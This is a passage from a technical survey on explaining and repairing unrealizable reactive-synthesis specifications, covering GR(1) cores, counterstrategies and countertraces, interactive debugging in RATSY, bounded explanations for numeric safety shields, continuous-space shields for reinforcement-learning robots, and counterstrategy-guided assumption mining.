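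Könighofer and colleagues apply this to each guarantee separately. For the contradictory guarantees G o and G ¬o, a different value of o can then satisfy each one, so removing o resolves the conflict. If a single choice of o had to satisfy both, the specification would stay unrealizable. They prefer the separate version because there would be no conflict if o did not exist. A designer can also see more easily how removing an output affects one guarantee than how it affects all of them together.

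Monotonicity still holds, since lifting a restriction never makes the system's task harder. The same algorithms therefore work on a combined set of guarantees and outputs. Könighofer gives an example with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, and four guarantees:

```
g₁:  F y₁
g₂:  F y₂
g₃:  F y₃
g₄:  G(y₁ = x₁ ∧ y₂ = x₂ ∧ y₃ = x₃)
```

The environment can keep any input false forever. The matching output must then stay false because of g₄, but must eventually be true because of g₁, g₂ or g₃. Delta debugging reduces the four guarantees and three outputs to g₃, g₄ and y₃. It takes 20 steps, but only six need a realizability check, because monotonicity settles the other 14. With y₁ and y₂ removed, g₄ requires only that y₃ always equals x₃, which makes the conflict with g₃ easy to see.

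In the 30 hardware variants, removing guarantees and outputs reduced the specifications by 90% on average. Removing guarantees alone can make a conflict harder to follow, because the system then has more legal moves and the designer has to understand why each one fails. Also removing irrelevant outputs leaves only choices that affect the conflict, which makes it easier to play through the game against a counterstrategy.

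## Showing how the environment wins: counterstrategies

An unrealizable core shows which guarantees conflict, but not how the conflict arises. The lift's core consists of Step, No-up, Answer 1 and Visit 3, and it is not obvious from this list that a single press of button 1 can strand the lift below floor 3. A counterstrategy explains the conflict by specifying which inputs the environment chooses in each situation to make every system fail.

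### Reading the strategy off the fixpoint

In GR(1) games, as in pure safety games, the environment can win from every state where the system cannot, so an unrealizable specification always has a counterstrategy. The reason lies in the operator Pre. If a state is not in Pre(S), some legal input leaves the system with no legal output that leads into S. The environment therefore has a matching operator of its own:

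```
Preₑ(S) = { s | there is a next input that ρₑ allows in s
                after which every output that ρₛ allows
                leads to a state in S }
```

Negating the three nested fixpoints for the winning region W replaces Pre with Preₑ, exchanges "and" with "or", and exchanges least with greatest fixpoints. For one justice assumption a and one justice guarantee g, the result is:

```
Wₑ = μZ. νY. μX. (¬g ∨ Preₑ(Z)) ∧ Preₑ(Y) ∧ (a ∨ Preₑ(X))
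```

Wₑ contains exactly the states outside W. If a specification is unrealizable, some legal initial input puts the game in Wₑ whatever the system outputs first, and the environment starts with that input.

The three conditions in the formula describe how the environment wins from there:

- Either g is false now, or the environment can force the game into states that it already knows to be winning (the Z part).
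- The environment can keep the game among states where all three conditions hold (the Y part).
- Either a is true now, or the environment can bring the game closer to a state where it is (the X part). Without this condition, the environment could block g by breaking its own assumption, and the system would win.

With several justice conditions, the environment has to block only one guarantee but must fulfil every assumption infinitely often.

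In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem were the first to build a counterstrategy for GR(1) from the intermediate sets of this computation. The set Z grows in layers Z₁, Z₂ and so on. From Z₁, the environment can block one guarantee forever. From a higher layer, it can either do the same or eventually force the game into a lower layer.

The smaller mine illustrates the layers. Its pump must be off in the step after methane and must run infinitely often, and there is no assumption about methane. The environment wins by supplying methane at every step, but the system may be able to run the pump once or twice first:

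| Methane | Pump | First layer that contains the state | How often the pump can still run, including now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Off | Z₁ | Never |
| Present | On | Z₂ | Once |
| Absent | Off | Z₂ | Once |
| Absent | On | Z₃ | Twice |

The counterstrategy has to remember two things: which assumption it will fulfil next, and which guarantee it is currently blocking, if it has chosen one. In each step it applies the first of these rules that fits:

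1. If some input forces the game into a lower layer, choose that input and forget the blocked guarantee.
2. If no guarantee is chosen, choose one that can be blocked from the current state.
3. If the next assumption on the list holds now, go on to the one after it.
4. Otherwise, move closer to a state where that assumption holds.

The environment has to forget the blocked guarantee in rule 1 because the system's answer can affect where the game enters the lower layer, and different guarantees may be blockable in different places. It also has to move down whenever it can, because otherwise the system might be able to fulfil all its guarantees infinitely often. The game never moves up and there are finitely many layers, so it eventually stays in one layer, where the environment fulfils every assumption and the blocked guarantee stays unmet.

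### Finite and infinite wins

The environment can win in two ways. In a finite win, the system runs out of legal outputs. In an infinite win, the system always has a legal output, but the environment postpones one of the system's goals forever. The formula covers both, because Preₑ(∅) contains the states in which some input leaves the system without a legal output.

The minepump without its no-overlap assumption is a finite win, and the environment needs only one step of inputs to secure it:

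| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High water | yes | no |
| Methane | yes | no |
| Pump | on or off | must be on and off at once |

These inputs form a countertrace, a fixed sequence of inputs that forces a violation whatever the system does. If neither high water nor methane occurs from step 2 on, the sequence also satisfies the drainage assumption.

In the smaller mine example, the environment wins over an infinite play. Constant methane is again a countertrace, but the system never breaks a rule at any particular step. A designer can see the failure only by noticing that the game has entered a loop in which the pump never runs.

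### Why counterstrategies grow large

The environment's inputs generally depend on what the system has done, so a counterstrategy is a machine with branches. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) defines it as a finite transition system with labelled states, in which every run satisfies the assumptions and violates a guarantee. In the construction by Könighofer and colleagues, each node combines a game state with the two remembered values. So with m justice assumptions and n justice guarantees, a single game state can appear in up to m(n + 1) nodes.

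The machine also needs a transition for every legal output, including outputs unrelated to the conflict. For the smaller mine, if methane is present from the start, two nodes are enough: one with the pump on, which the game can visit only in the first step, and one with the pump off. If the system also controls ten warning lamps that it may switch freely, each node splits into 1,024. The machine then has 2,048 nodes and about two million transitions, even though the environment still only supplies methane.

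Counterstrategies for real specifications can have thousands of states. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), the developers added an input that acknowledges when the fork may be lifted. This made the specification unrealizable, with a counterstrategy of 3,735 states, and they could not easily reduce the problem by removing irrelevant parts. For shields whose inputs are numbers, *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) warns that the environment's strategy may also be hard to interpret.

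A counterstrategy computed from a core is usually a smaller machine, and it also works for the full specification. The cores of Könighofer and colleagues can also leave out outputs. In the mine example, this would remove the ten lamps and return the machine to two nodes.

### Searching for a countertrace

A countertrace is easier to follow than a counterstrategy because it has no branches, but some unrealizable specifications have none. Suppose the mine's pump needs time to start, and the designer requires it to run in the step before high water and to be off in the step before methane:

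```
G(X highwater → pump)
G(X methane → ¬pump)
```

High water and methane still never occur together. The environment wins by sending methane in the next step if the pump is on and high water if it is off. However, no fixed sequence of inputs defeats every system. For any sequence without overlap, some pump schedule satisfies the specification, and a system could happen to follow that schedule. The guarantee G(y ↔ X x) has no countertrace for the same reason.

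In such cases, a few input sequences may explain the problem without a full machine. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) calls a set of sequences a counterexample set if every strategy of the system loses against at least one of them. In this mine, two sequences suffice. They share a first step, then one continues with methane and the other with high water. The system has to set the pump before it can tell which one it faces.

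The environment may also have to observe the system to satisfy its own assumptions. Five of the lift's six cores have the same countertrace, in which all buttons stay off. The sixth, with Step, No-up, Answer 1 and Visit 3, has no countertrace. If all buttons stay off, a lift that starts at floor 3 can remain there. The environment therefore has to press button 1, which must stay on until the lift arrives and then go off. A fixed sequence would turn the button off at a preset time, and would break this assumption if the lift arrived earlier or later.

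An algorithm can decide exactly whether a countertrace exists by removing the outputs from the game's automaton and then complementing it, but the complement can be exponentially larger. Könighofer and colleagues consider this too expensive and use a heuristic that starts from a finished counterstrategy:

1. Keep a set of all positions (pairs of game state and memory) that the game could be in after the inputs so far.
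2. Find an input that the counterstrategy allows in every one of these positions, and add it to the trace. If there is none, give up.
3. Compute the new set of possible positions.
4. Stop if this set lies inside an earlier one, since the inputs chosen from that point on can then repeat forever. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Their example is the controller for the two philosophers, reduced to the core in which the first philosopher must not go hungry forever but must never eat if the food is always poisoned. At the start, the counterstrategy allows only one input, in which the food is poisoned and nobody is hungry. The controller may or may not feed the first philosopher, which gives two possible positions. In one, the counterstrategy allows either the first philosopher alone or both to be hungry next, and in the other it allows only the first. The heuristic picks the input that is allowed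 in both positions. That input leads back to the same two positions, and the heuristic stops. In the resulting countertrace, the food is always poisoned and the first philosopher is hungry from the second step on.

The heuristic can miss a countertrace that exists. It may pick an unsuitable input early, which backtracking could fix, or the counterstrategy it starts from may not contain every way to win. The search can take exponentially many steps, but every countertrace in the experiments was shorter than ten steps.

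### Playing against the environment

A designer cannot run an unrealizable specification to see where it fails, because no system implements it. But the designer usually has a system in mind. To find out why the intended behaviour fails, Könighofer and colleagues let the designer play the system against the counterstrategy, an idea for which they thank Amir Pnueli. The tool supplies the inputs and the designer chooses outputs that seem right, but the designer always loses. *Counter Play-Out* (2013) describes the same exchange of roles for specifications that consist of scenarios.

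Könighofer and colleagues built the game into RATSY, a free tool for analysing requirements and synthesizing systems. RATSY plots each signal over time and colours the values the player chose differently from those that followed automatically. If it has found a countertrace, it shows the whole trace at the start, so the player can plan against known inputs. It also shows which guarantee the environment is blocking, which assumption it is trying to fulfil, and which layer the game is in. From layer Zₐ, the player can fulfil the blocked guarantee at most a − 1 more times. So a player in the smaller mine who manages to run the pump can see that this success will not last.

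In the bus arbiter with the added requirement on DECIDE, a player who faces the countertrace can influence who gets the bus only at the beginning. Either master 1 gets it or master 0 keeps it, and the other master then waits forever, so the player needs only two plays to see every option fail.

RATSY can also draw a graph of all possible plays. Each node is a position the game can reach, and each edge shows the inputs and outputs that lead from one position to the next. The player can use the graph to see how the environment would respond to a move and rule out some moves without trying them.

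### What the RATSY experiments measured

Könighofer and colleagues tested these simplifications on the same 30 faulty variants of a bus arbiter and a data buffer that they used to compare algorithms for finding cores. They computed one counterstrategy for each full specification and another for a core, and stopped drawing a graph when it reached 1,000 nodes.

| Variant | Nodes in graph: full / core | Countertrace found: full / core | Time for full counterstrategy | Time for core |
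|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 5 masters, added justice guarantee | 683 / 5 | yes / yes | 493 s | 8 s |
| Arbiter, 5 masters, added safety guarantee | over 1,000 / 43 | yes / yes | 96 s | 12 s |
| Arbiter, 5 masters, a different added safety guarantee | 7 / 63 | yes / yes | 26 s | 7 s |
| Buffer, 100 senders, added safety guarantee | 262 / 4 | no / yes | 65 s | 263 s |
| Buffer, 20 senders, added justice guarantee | over 1,000 / 58 | no / no | 1.6 s | 4.7 s |

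Graphs built from a core had at most 63 nodes, and half had at most seven. With the full specifications, four graphs reached the limit of 1,000 nodes and three more computations timed out. In three arbiter variants, the graph was larger with the core because the system's additional legal moves added branches.

The heuristic found a countertrace for 18 of the 30 full specifications, or 60%. With cores, it found one in 23 of the 29 cases where the core computation finished, or about 80%. It succeeded for every arbiter variant. The six failures were all data buffers, three with a missing justice assumption and three with an added justice guarantee. The results do not show whether those six have no countertrace or the heuristic missed it. In earlier experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, the heuristic succeeded on all 17 variants after minimization, so the success rate depends on the choice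 of errors.

Computing a core first also often saves time. For the 29 variants, finding the cores took about 28 minutes in total, while computing counterstrategies for the full specifications took about 41 minutes. Once a core was found, computing its counterstrategy took negligible time, and searching for a countertrace took a fraction of a second. For the remaining variant, a buffer with 100 senders, the core computation exceeded its 11-hour limit, although computing the counterstrategy for the full specification took only 41 seconds. A designer with a very large specification may therefore want to run both computations in parallel.

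### Merging states: the justice violations transition system

A core reduces the specification before a tool computes the counterstrategy. *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* (Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) instead represents the counterstrategy more compactly. In a justice violations transition system (JVTS), a node stands for a set of concrete states and carries invariants, formulas that hold throughout the set and help explain how the environment forces the violation.

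In the smaller mine with ten lamps, a symbolic node labelled "methane present, pump off" can replace 1,024 concrete ones. Removing the lamps from the specification would have the same effect here, but symbolic nodes can also merge states that differ in variables that matter elsewhere in the strategy. The algorithm computes the sets directly, without listing the concrete states. The designer can play against the JVTS using either sets of states or individual values.

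Kuvent and colleagues evaluated the JVTS on 14 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots and on benchmarks from the literature. They report that explicit counterstrategies often contain thousands of states and that the JVTS was much smaller in most cases. It was also faster to compute, by orders of magnitude according to one version of their abstract. A JVTS with few nodes can still be hard to understand, because an invariant over many variables can be as hard to read as the states it replaces. Spectra can produce both explicit counterstrategies and the JVTS. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom also use the JVTS to generate new assumptions in *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (2019).

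### Whether people understand the explanations

Most evaluations measure the size of an explanation or the time it takes to compute. Könighofer and colleagues treat the number of nodes in the graph as a good indicator of how difficult the game is for a player, but they did not test this with players. They also claim, from their own experience, that countertraces are much easier to understand than counterstrategies, which they call a subjective impression in their earlier paper. The claim is plausible because a countertrace gives the player one fixed set of inputs to think about, but they designed the method and know the specifications well, so they are not typical users.

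In the forklift project, playing the intended system against the counterstrategy often helped developers understand the problem better, but some causes remained very difficult to trace back to the specification. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016) describes a similar experience with Termite, a synthesis tool with an interactive debugger. The game greatly simplified debugging, but only for developers who understood both the specification and the controller they expected. Developers who do not know what a correct system would do cannot recognize the move where the game departs from it.

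The most direct evidence comes from *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma’ayan and Maoz, 2023), which followed 20 computer science students who worked in pairs with Spectra for a semester. They wrote controllers for patrolling robots, a vacuum cleaner and a road junction. About 12% of the specifications they saved were unrealizable, and roughly a tenth of the project discussions concerned this problem. The students could compute both cores and counterstrategies. Several teams found these tools helpful in many cases, but the successes the paper describes in detail involved cores. One team got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states and wrote that in such cases "we just prefer to change tactics".

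The students had no training in how synthesis works, because Ma'ayan and Maoz wanted them to treat the tool as a black box. An engineer with such training might get more out of a counterstrategy. The researchers left out the JVTS because they introduced only features that seemed mature and usable enough, so the study does not test whether the JVTS's invariants help. It also had no control group, so it does not show whether having a counterstrategy helped the students repair specifications faster.

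Spectra's tool for stepping through realizable controllers lets the user set the inputs and outputs one step at a time. The student teams that used it found it valuable for small specifications but too hard to use when there were many variables. An interactive game against a counterstrategy requires the same kind of step-by-step choices, so it is likely to depend just as much on removing irrelevant outputs first.

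Ma’ayan and Maoz suggest that engineers might learn more from a single path of concrete values that ends in a dead end, even though the explanation would be incomplete. For the minepump, such a path has two steps and covers the whole problem, because the inputs do not depend on the pump. In the variant where the inputs do depend on it, one path would show only what happens if the pump is on, and the designer might conclude that switching it off solves the problem. An infinite win has no dead end, so the path would have to end in a loop and be labelled with the goal that the system never reaches.

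## Explaining unrealizable shields over numbers and continuous spaces

The variables in the specifications so far are true or false, but a robot's sensors report distances and angles, and its actions are speeds and accelerations. A designer can divide these ranges into cells, but a fine grid makes the game very large, and a coarse one can make the shield over-restrictive, as with the corridor robot whose sensor merged three cells into one "doorway". Linear temporal logic modulo theories avoids the grid by allowing comparisons between numbers, such as x < 2, wherever LTL has a Boolean variable. A "theory" is a kind of number together with its operations, such as the integers with addition.

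With numeric variables, each player can have infinitely many moves at each step, so an algorithm can no longer solve the game by going through sets of states one by one.

### Boolean abstraction

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, translate such a specification into ordinary LTL that is realizable exactly when the original is. A specification contains only finitely many comparisons, so only finitely many combinations of true and false matter, however many numbers the players can choose from. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x and the system answers with an integer y:

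```
G( (x < 2 → X (y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x) )
```

The translation replaces x < 2, y > 1 and y < x with Boolean variables p, q and r, which gives G((p → X q) ∧ (¬p → r)). This formula alone is too easy for the system, which could make q and r true in every step. With actual integers that can be impossible, since no integer y is both above 1 and below 2. The translation therefore adds a constraint that lists what the system can achieve after each kind of input:

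| Input | y > 1 and y < x | Only y > 1 | Only y < x | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| x > 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the translated game, the environment picks a row and the system picks an entry marked "yes". Every x belongs to exactly one row, and every "yes" stands for at least one value of y, so a player who wins one game can copy the strategy into the other. The environment never needs the last row, because x = 2 leaves the system strictly fewer options.

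Whether a shield exists can depend on the kind of number used. This specification is unrealizable over the integers but realizable over the real numbers, where the system can always play y = 1.5. Rounding a continuous quantity to whole units may therefore create a conflict that the physical system does not have.

Building the table can take a long time. For each set of combinations, the algorithm uses an SMT solver, a program that decides formulas about numbers, to check whether some input leaves exactly that set available to the system. With n comparisons there are 2^(2^n) sets, or 256 for three comparisons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. Rodríguez and Sánchez use each answer to rule out many other sets, and needed 14,733 queries and about 400 seconds for one specification with six comparisons. Their hardest case, a group of 12 comparisons from a train controller, took almost two hours. Checking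 each translated specification for realizability then took less than seven seconds.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) builds shields from the translation. At each step, the shield finds the row that the current input belongs to, a Boolean controller selects a combination of truth values, and the shield converts this combination back into a number. The shield uses that number only if the agent's output breaks a rule. Suppose y must exceed 9 in the step after x < 10, and must not exceed x when x ≥ 10. If x is 5 and then 10, and the agent outputs y = 11 at the second step, the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

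### Unrolling the specification

Counterstrategies for specifications over numbers can be hard to read. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) instead looks for the shortest way the environment can force a violation. Its method, bounded unrealizability checking, applies to safety requirements. It writes out the specification for k steps, with separate variables for each step, and uses a solver to find inputs that break it. If there are none, it tries k + 1 steps.

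An unconditional explanation is a fixed list of inputs that works whatever the system does, so it is a countertrace that ends after k steps. The search for one has the form

```
∃ x₁ … xₖ  ∀ y₁ … yₖ  ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₖ)
```

where φᵢ is the specification at step i. Any requirement that refers to a step after k counts as satisfied, so the solver can only report violations that have already happened.

For the specification above, k = 1 leaves a single requirement, that y₁ < x₁ if x₁ ≥ 2. The system can meet it with y₁ = x₁ − 1, so the solver finds nothing. For k = 2 there are three requirements:

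```
x₁ < 2  →  y₂ > 1
x₁ ≥ 2  →  y₁ < x₁
x₂ ≥ 2  →  y₂ < x₂
```

The solver can now return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The first input forces y₂ above 1 and the second forces it below 2, so no integer value of y₂ works, whatever y₁ is.

Many other answers are valid, since x₁ could be any integer below 2. The designer can have the solver find the easiest one to interpret. If x is a physical quantity that changes gradually, 1 followed by 2 is more informative than −50 followed by 2, because it shows that the environment can win without a sudden jump.

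### Letting the environment react

Since some unrealizable specifications have no countertrace, the paper also searches for conditional explanations, in which each input can depend on all earlier outputs. The quantifiers then alternate:

```
∃ x₁ ∀ y₁  ∃ x₂ ∀ y₂  …  ∃ xₖ ∀ yₖ  ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₖ)
```

The solver's answer is a value for x₁ and a function for each later input. The paper illustrates the difference with a specification that has both kinds of explanation, again over the integers:

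| Current input | Requirement |
|---|---|
| x < 5 | y > 9 three steps later |
| 5 ≤ x < 10 | If y < 0 now, y > 9 in the next step; otherwise y ≤ 9 in the next step |
| 10 ≤ x ≤ 15 | y < x now |
| x > 15 | y > x now |

The shortest unconditional explanation takes four steps. The environment plays x = 0, then anything for two steps, then x = 10. In the fourth step, y must be above 9 and below 10.

A conditional explanation needs only two steps. The environment plays x = 7 and looks at y. If y is negative, the next y must be above 9, so the environment plays 10, which requires y < 10. Otherwise the next y must be at most 9, so it plays 18, which requires y > 18. (The paper prints the dividing line as y < 5 instead of y < 0. With that line the system could escape by playing 2 and then 9.)

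Neither explanation is better in every respect. The paper measures an explanation's quality by its length k and by o, the number of times the environment has to look at earlier moves. An explanation that is at least as good on both measures is preferable, but there is no general rule for weighing two extra steps against one observation. A designer may want both explanations, since they can have different causes. For example, removing the requirement for x < 5 eliminates the unconditional explanation but not the conditional one.

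The search can also stop between the two extremes. In a ten-step explanation, for example, the environment might observe the system only once, after step 5. The paper proposes such semi-conditional explanations but leaves testing them to future work.

### What a search result proves

Both searches are sound, meaning that any explanation they find proves the specification unrealizable. The unconditional search is incomplete, because it can fail at every length even when the specification is unrealizable. The conditional search finds an explanation for every unrealizable safety specification if k is large enough and the solver finishes.

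A conditional search that finds nothing up to k = 10 shows only that the environment cannot force a violation within 10 steps. The specification may be realizable, or the environment may need more steps. When the paper's pseudocode for the conditional search over Boolean variables reaches the limit, it returns "unreal". It should return "uncertain", as the paper's unconditional search does.

A tool can run either search in two ways. It can pass the numeric formula directly to an SMT solver that handles quantifiers, an approach called Q-SMT. This avoids Boolean abstraction, but the solver may never finish or may return "unknown". Or the tool can apply Boolean abstraction first and use a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF). The QBF solver is guaranteed to finish given enough time and memory, and the tool then converts each Boolean input back into a number from the matching row. The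 conversion preserves length, so an explanation of k steps exists for the original specification exactly when one exists for its Boolean abstraction.

### A drone in the wind

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* applies the method to a simulated drone that must reach a goal while avoiding four circular zones. The drone may be inside a zone for at most one of any five consecutive steps. The designers train the drone first and then specify a shield, which turns out to be unrealizable because of the wind.

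This can happen with the simulation's parameters. Along each axis, the drone can move itself by up to 0.5 units per step, and the wind can move it by up to 0.6. One zone has its centre at (5.5, 8) and a radius of 3.5. Suppose the drone is at (1.99, 8), just outside the zone's left edge, and the wind blows to the right at nearly full strength for two steps. Even at full thrust to the left, the drone drifts about 0.1 to the right each step. Steering up or down does not take it around the circle quickly enough, so it is inside the zone after each step.

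The paper presents one explanation of each kind, as drawings of the flight path:

- **Unconditional:** the wind pushes the drone into a zone whatever it does. The specification allows wind that is too strong for the drone.
- **Conditional:** the wind pushes the drone off course, the drone recovers, and a stronger gust from the opposite direction then causes a collision. The specification allows the wind to change direction from one step to the next, which the paper considers unrealistic.

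One explanation suggests lowering the maximum wind speed in the environment model, and the other suggests limiting how fast the wind can turn. The paper does not test whether these changes make the specification realizable, or whether designers find the fault sooner when they see the explanations.

### Running times

The experiments use eight benchmarks based on industrial systems such as a lift, a train and a USB controller. Each benchmark has two versions, one with an explanation of the chosen length and one without. One version is the original, and the researchers changed it slightly to make the other. The results therefore measure how long the searches take, but give little evidence of how often real mistakes have short explanations.

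The table summarizes the times for the 16 specifications, without the time for Boolean abstraction:

| Search | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, Q-SMT | All, under 0.5 s | – | All, 11–19 s |
| Unconditional, QBF | All, under 0.05 s | – | All, 8–14 s |
| Conditional, Q-SMT | 11 of 16, 8 min to 2.2 h | 3 of 16, 11 min to 2 h | – |
| Conditional, QBF | All, 6 min to 1.5 h | 8 of 16, 8 min to 1.8 h | – |

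A specification may need a long search if it combines short and long deadlines. If one requirement has a deadline of 0.2 seconds and another has a deadline of 20 seconds, each step can last at most 0.2 seconds, so the search has to cover 100 steps. A conditional search of 10 steps would cover only two seconds.

The paper's results for conditional searches are better than its text suggests. The text gives 5 steps as the usual limit for Q-SMT, but the results include times for 10 steps on 11 of the 16 specifications. It gives 10 steps as the usual limit for QBF, but half of the specifications reached 20.

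The comparison between the two solvers is less reliable than it looks, because the times have constant ratios that separate measurements would be unlikely to produce. In every row, the unconditional QBF time at 50 and at 100 steps is 70% of the Q-SMT time, rounded down, and the Q-SMT time at 50 steps is exactly twice the time at 10.

The preprocessing times of 3 to 7 seconds also seem to be mislabelled. The paper describes them as the time taken by Boolean abstraction, but for the six benchmarks it shares with Rodríguez and Sánchez, they are identical to the times the earlier work reports for checking realizability after abstraction. In that work, abstraction took about half a minute for the lift and three hours for the train. Even with the shorter times, QBF is faster overall at 100 steps for only 9 of the 16 specifications. The case for abstraction is stronger for conditional searches,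 where Q-SMT often returned no answer.

### Realizable shields for continuous robots

An explanation helps after a specification has failed. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check realizability before deployment. The check treats the sensor readings and the shield's memory as inputs that the environment controls, and the robot's action as the output. If the specification passes, the shield always has a permitted action, whatever the readings and memory.

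Boolean abstraction creates a difficulty here, because it does not allow comparisons between values from different steps. A robot's next position is its current position plus its movement, and a specification that can refer to earlier values without restriction makes realizability undecidable. Kim and colleagues avoid this by dividing the space into finitely many regions and predicting which one the robot will enter. For a position x, a movement a and each region r, they assume

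```
G( (x + a) ∈ r  →  X (x ∈ r) )
```

Each comparison now uses values from a single step. The positions and actions remain continuous, and the regions only carry information from one step to the next. The rewriting works if the current state and action determine the next values that the specification refers to, so the designer needs an accurate model of the part of the robot's movement that matters for safety.

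The main test uses a wheeled robot that must reach a target in an unfamiliar room. The robot measures the distance to obstacles with 23 laser beams and chooses how far to move and turn. The collision rules forbid a turn when a beam detects an obstacle too close on the relevant side, and limit each movement to the free distance ahead or behind.

These rules can leave the robot moving back and forth without reaching its target, so Kim and colleagues add a rule against repetition. The shield stores the robot's latest positions and actions in a queue, sorted into cells, and forbids an action if the robot recently took a similar one in a similar position. This can break a loop but does not guarantee that the robot reaches its target.

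The extra rule can also make the specification unrealizable. Kim and colleagues ran several versions for 500 episodes each without checking realizability first, and counted the episodes in which the shield had no permitted action:

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The version with a queue of 100 and 30 action cells never failed in these runs, but the realizability check rejected it. A robot that stays in one place long enough could fill the queue with all 30 kinds of action and have no allowed action left. With a queue of 13, the rule can forbid at most 13 of the 30. In their other experiments, Kim and colleagues used a version that passed the check. It appears to have been the one with a queue of 13 and 30 action cells, although their text gives the two numbers in the opposite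 order.

Testing alone could not have ruled out failures, since 500 episodes without one are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. The check covers every combination of readings and memory, but some of these combinations may never occur, so it can reject a shield that would always have had a permitted action in practice.

The next table shows how a fully trained agent performed with and without access to the laser readings. Each figure is an average over five sets of 100 runs.

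| Shield | Trained agent: success / collision | Without laser readings: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 3% | 22% / 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Collision and repetition rules | 90% / 0% | 47% / 1% |
| Same, with the safe action closest to the agent's choice | 92% / 0% | 69% / 1% |

The gains in success are about as large as the variation between sets of runs for the trained agent, but much larger for the agent without laser readings. Collision rules alone turned most of that agent's crashes into timeouts, and choosing the closest safe action helped more than the repetition rule did. In the continuous action space, the shield can use a solver to find the permitted action that changes the robot's turn least.

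The remaining 1% of collisions happened even though the specification was realizable. Kim and colleagues attribute them to obstacles that the 23 beams did not detect, and expect that more beams would prevent them. In a simulation where four agents cross a map and can see everything relevant, the shield eliminated collisions. Without it, the four models tested, none of which had learned to avoid collisions, collided in 34% to 47% of runs. The shield raised their success rates from 53–66% to 93–97%.

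## Generating environment assumptions that restore realizability

A designer with an unrealizable specification can weaken its guarantees or assume more about the environment. Assuming more leaves every guarantee in place, and several algorithms can propose suitable assumptions. If φₑ stands for the existing assumptions and φₛ for the guarantees, the algorithms look for a refinement, which is a set of additional assumptions ψ with these properties:

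```
(φₑ ∧ ψ) → φₛ   is realizable
φₑ ∧ ψ          is satisfiable
```

The second property rules out the trivial repair of adding contradictory assumptions. No refinement can resolve guarantees that conflict on every trace, such as G o and G ¬o. Neither property requires ψ to hold in the real environment. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions to make the specification realizable rather than to describe the environment faithfully.

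### Forbidding moves and requiring fair ones

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) derive assumptions directly from the game graph. They find the states from which the system and the environment could satisfy the specification by cooperating, then forbid every environment move that leaves this set. In the minepump without its assumptions, the game can continue from any state except the two with both high water and methane. Forbidding the inputs that lead to those two states gives the no-overlap assumption.

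If a specification has only safety requirements, forbidding certain environment moves is enough, because the system can respond to every permitted input in a way that keeps the game inside the set. Liveness requirements may also need fairness assumptions, which state that if the game visits a certain state infinitely often, the environment makes a certain move from that state infinitely often.

In the smaller mine, where the pump must run infinitely often but not in the step after methane, the algorithm forbids no environment moves, because the environment could always cooperate by keeping methane away. It is then enough to assume that one move is fair. If the game visits the state with methane present and the pump off infinitely often, methane must be absent in the next step infinitely often. The pump can run in the step after each of these absences.

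Chatterjee and colleagues can efficiently compute a minimal set of forbidden moves. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is computationally hard, so they compute a locally minimal set, which becomes insufficient if any single move loses its fairness condition. They find this set by solving games that include random choices. A random choice that recurs forever selects each option infinitely often with probability one, so it can represent a fair environment.

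This approach covers all of LTL, but the resulting assumption is an automaton. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that it may have no equivalent LTL formula and can be hard to understand. The assumption can also be absurd. For example, the algorithm would repair the guarantee G(y ↔ X x) by forbidding every input that differs from the system's prediction.

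### The counterstrategy-guided loop

Many later methods propose short GR(1) formulas and use counterstrategies to find them. Their common loop looks like this:

```
queue ← { no new assumptions }
while the queue is not empty:
    take the first refinement ψ from the queue
    if φₑ ∧ ψ is unsatisfiable: discard ψ
    else if (φₑ ∧ ψ) → φₛ is realizable: return ψ
    else:
        compute a counterstrategy
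        generate assumptions that exclude it
        for each such assumption a:
            add ψ ∧ a to the end of the queue
```

Every play of a counterstrategy satisfies the current assumptions, so adding an assumption that at least one of these plays violates excludes that counterstrategy, although the environment may have others. The loop adds longer refinements to the end of the queue, so it tries all refinements with one new assumption before any with two.

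Alur and colleagues also limit the number of rounds. Their search is sound, because any refinement it returns makes the specification realizable, but incomplete, because it can miss a refinement that needs more rounds than the limit allows.

The methods differ mainly in how they generate the assumption a. *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (Li, Dworkin and Seshia, 2011) has the designer supply templates, which are formulas with placeholders. For example, FG ?b means that ?b always holds from some point on, where ?b can be any variable or its negation. The algorithm fills in the placeholders in every possible way, looks for a formula that holds throughout the counterstrategy, and uses its negation as the new assumption. In the smaller mine, the environment wins by keeping methane always present, which satisfies FG methane, so the algorithm can propose GF ¬methane.

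The designer has to know which templates will be useful, and the number of ways to fill them in grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most of the filled-in templates do not hold in the counterstrategy, so the algorithm wastes time checking them.

### Patterns from the graph of the counterstrategy

Alur and colleagues derive the templates, which they call patterns, from the counterstrategy itself. They use three forms:

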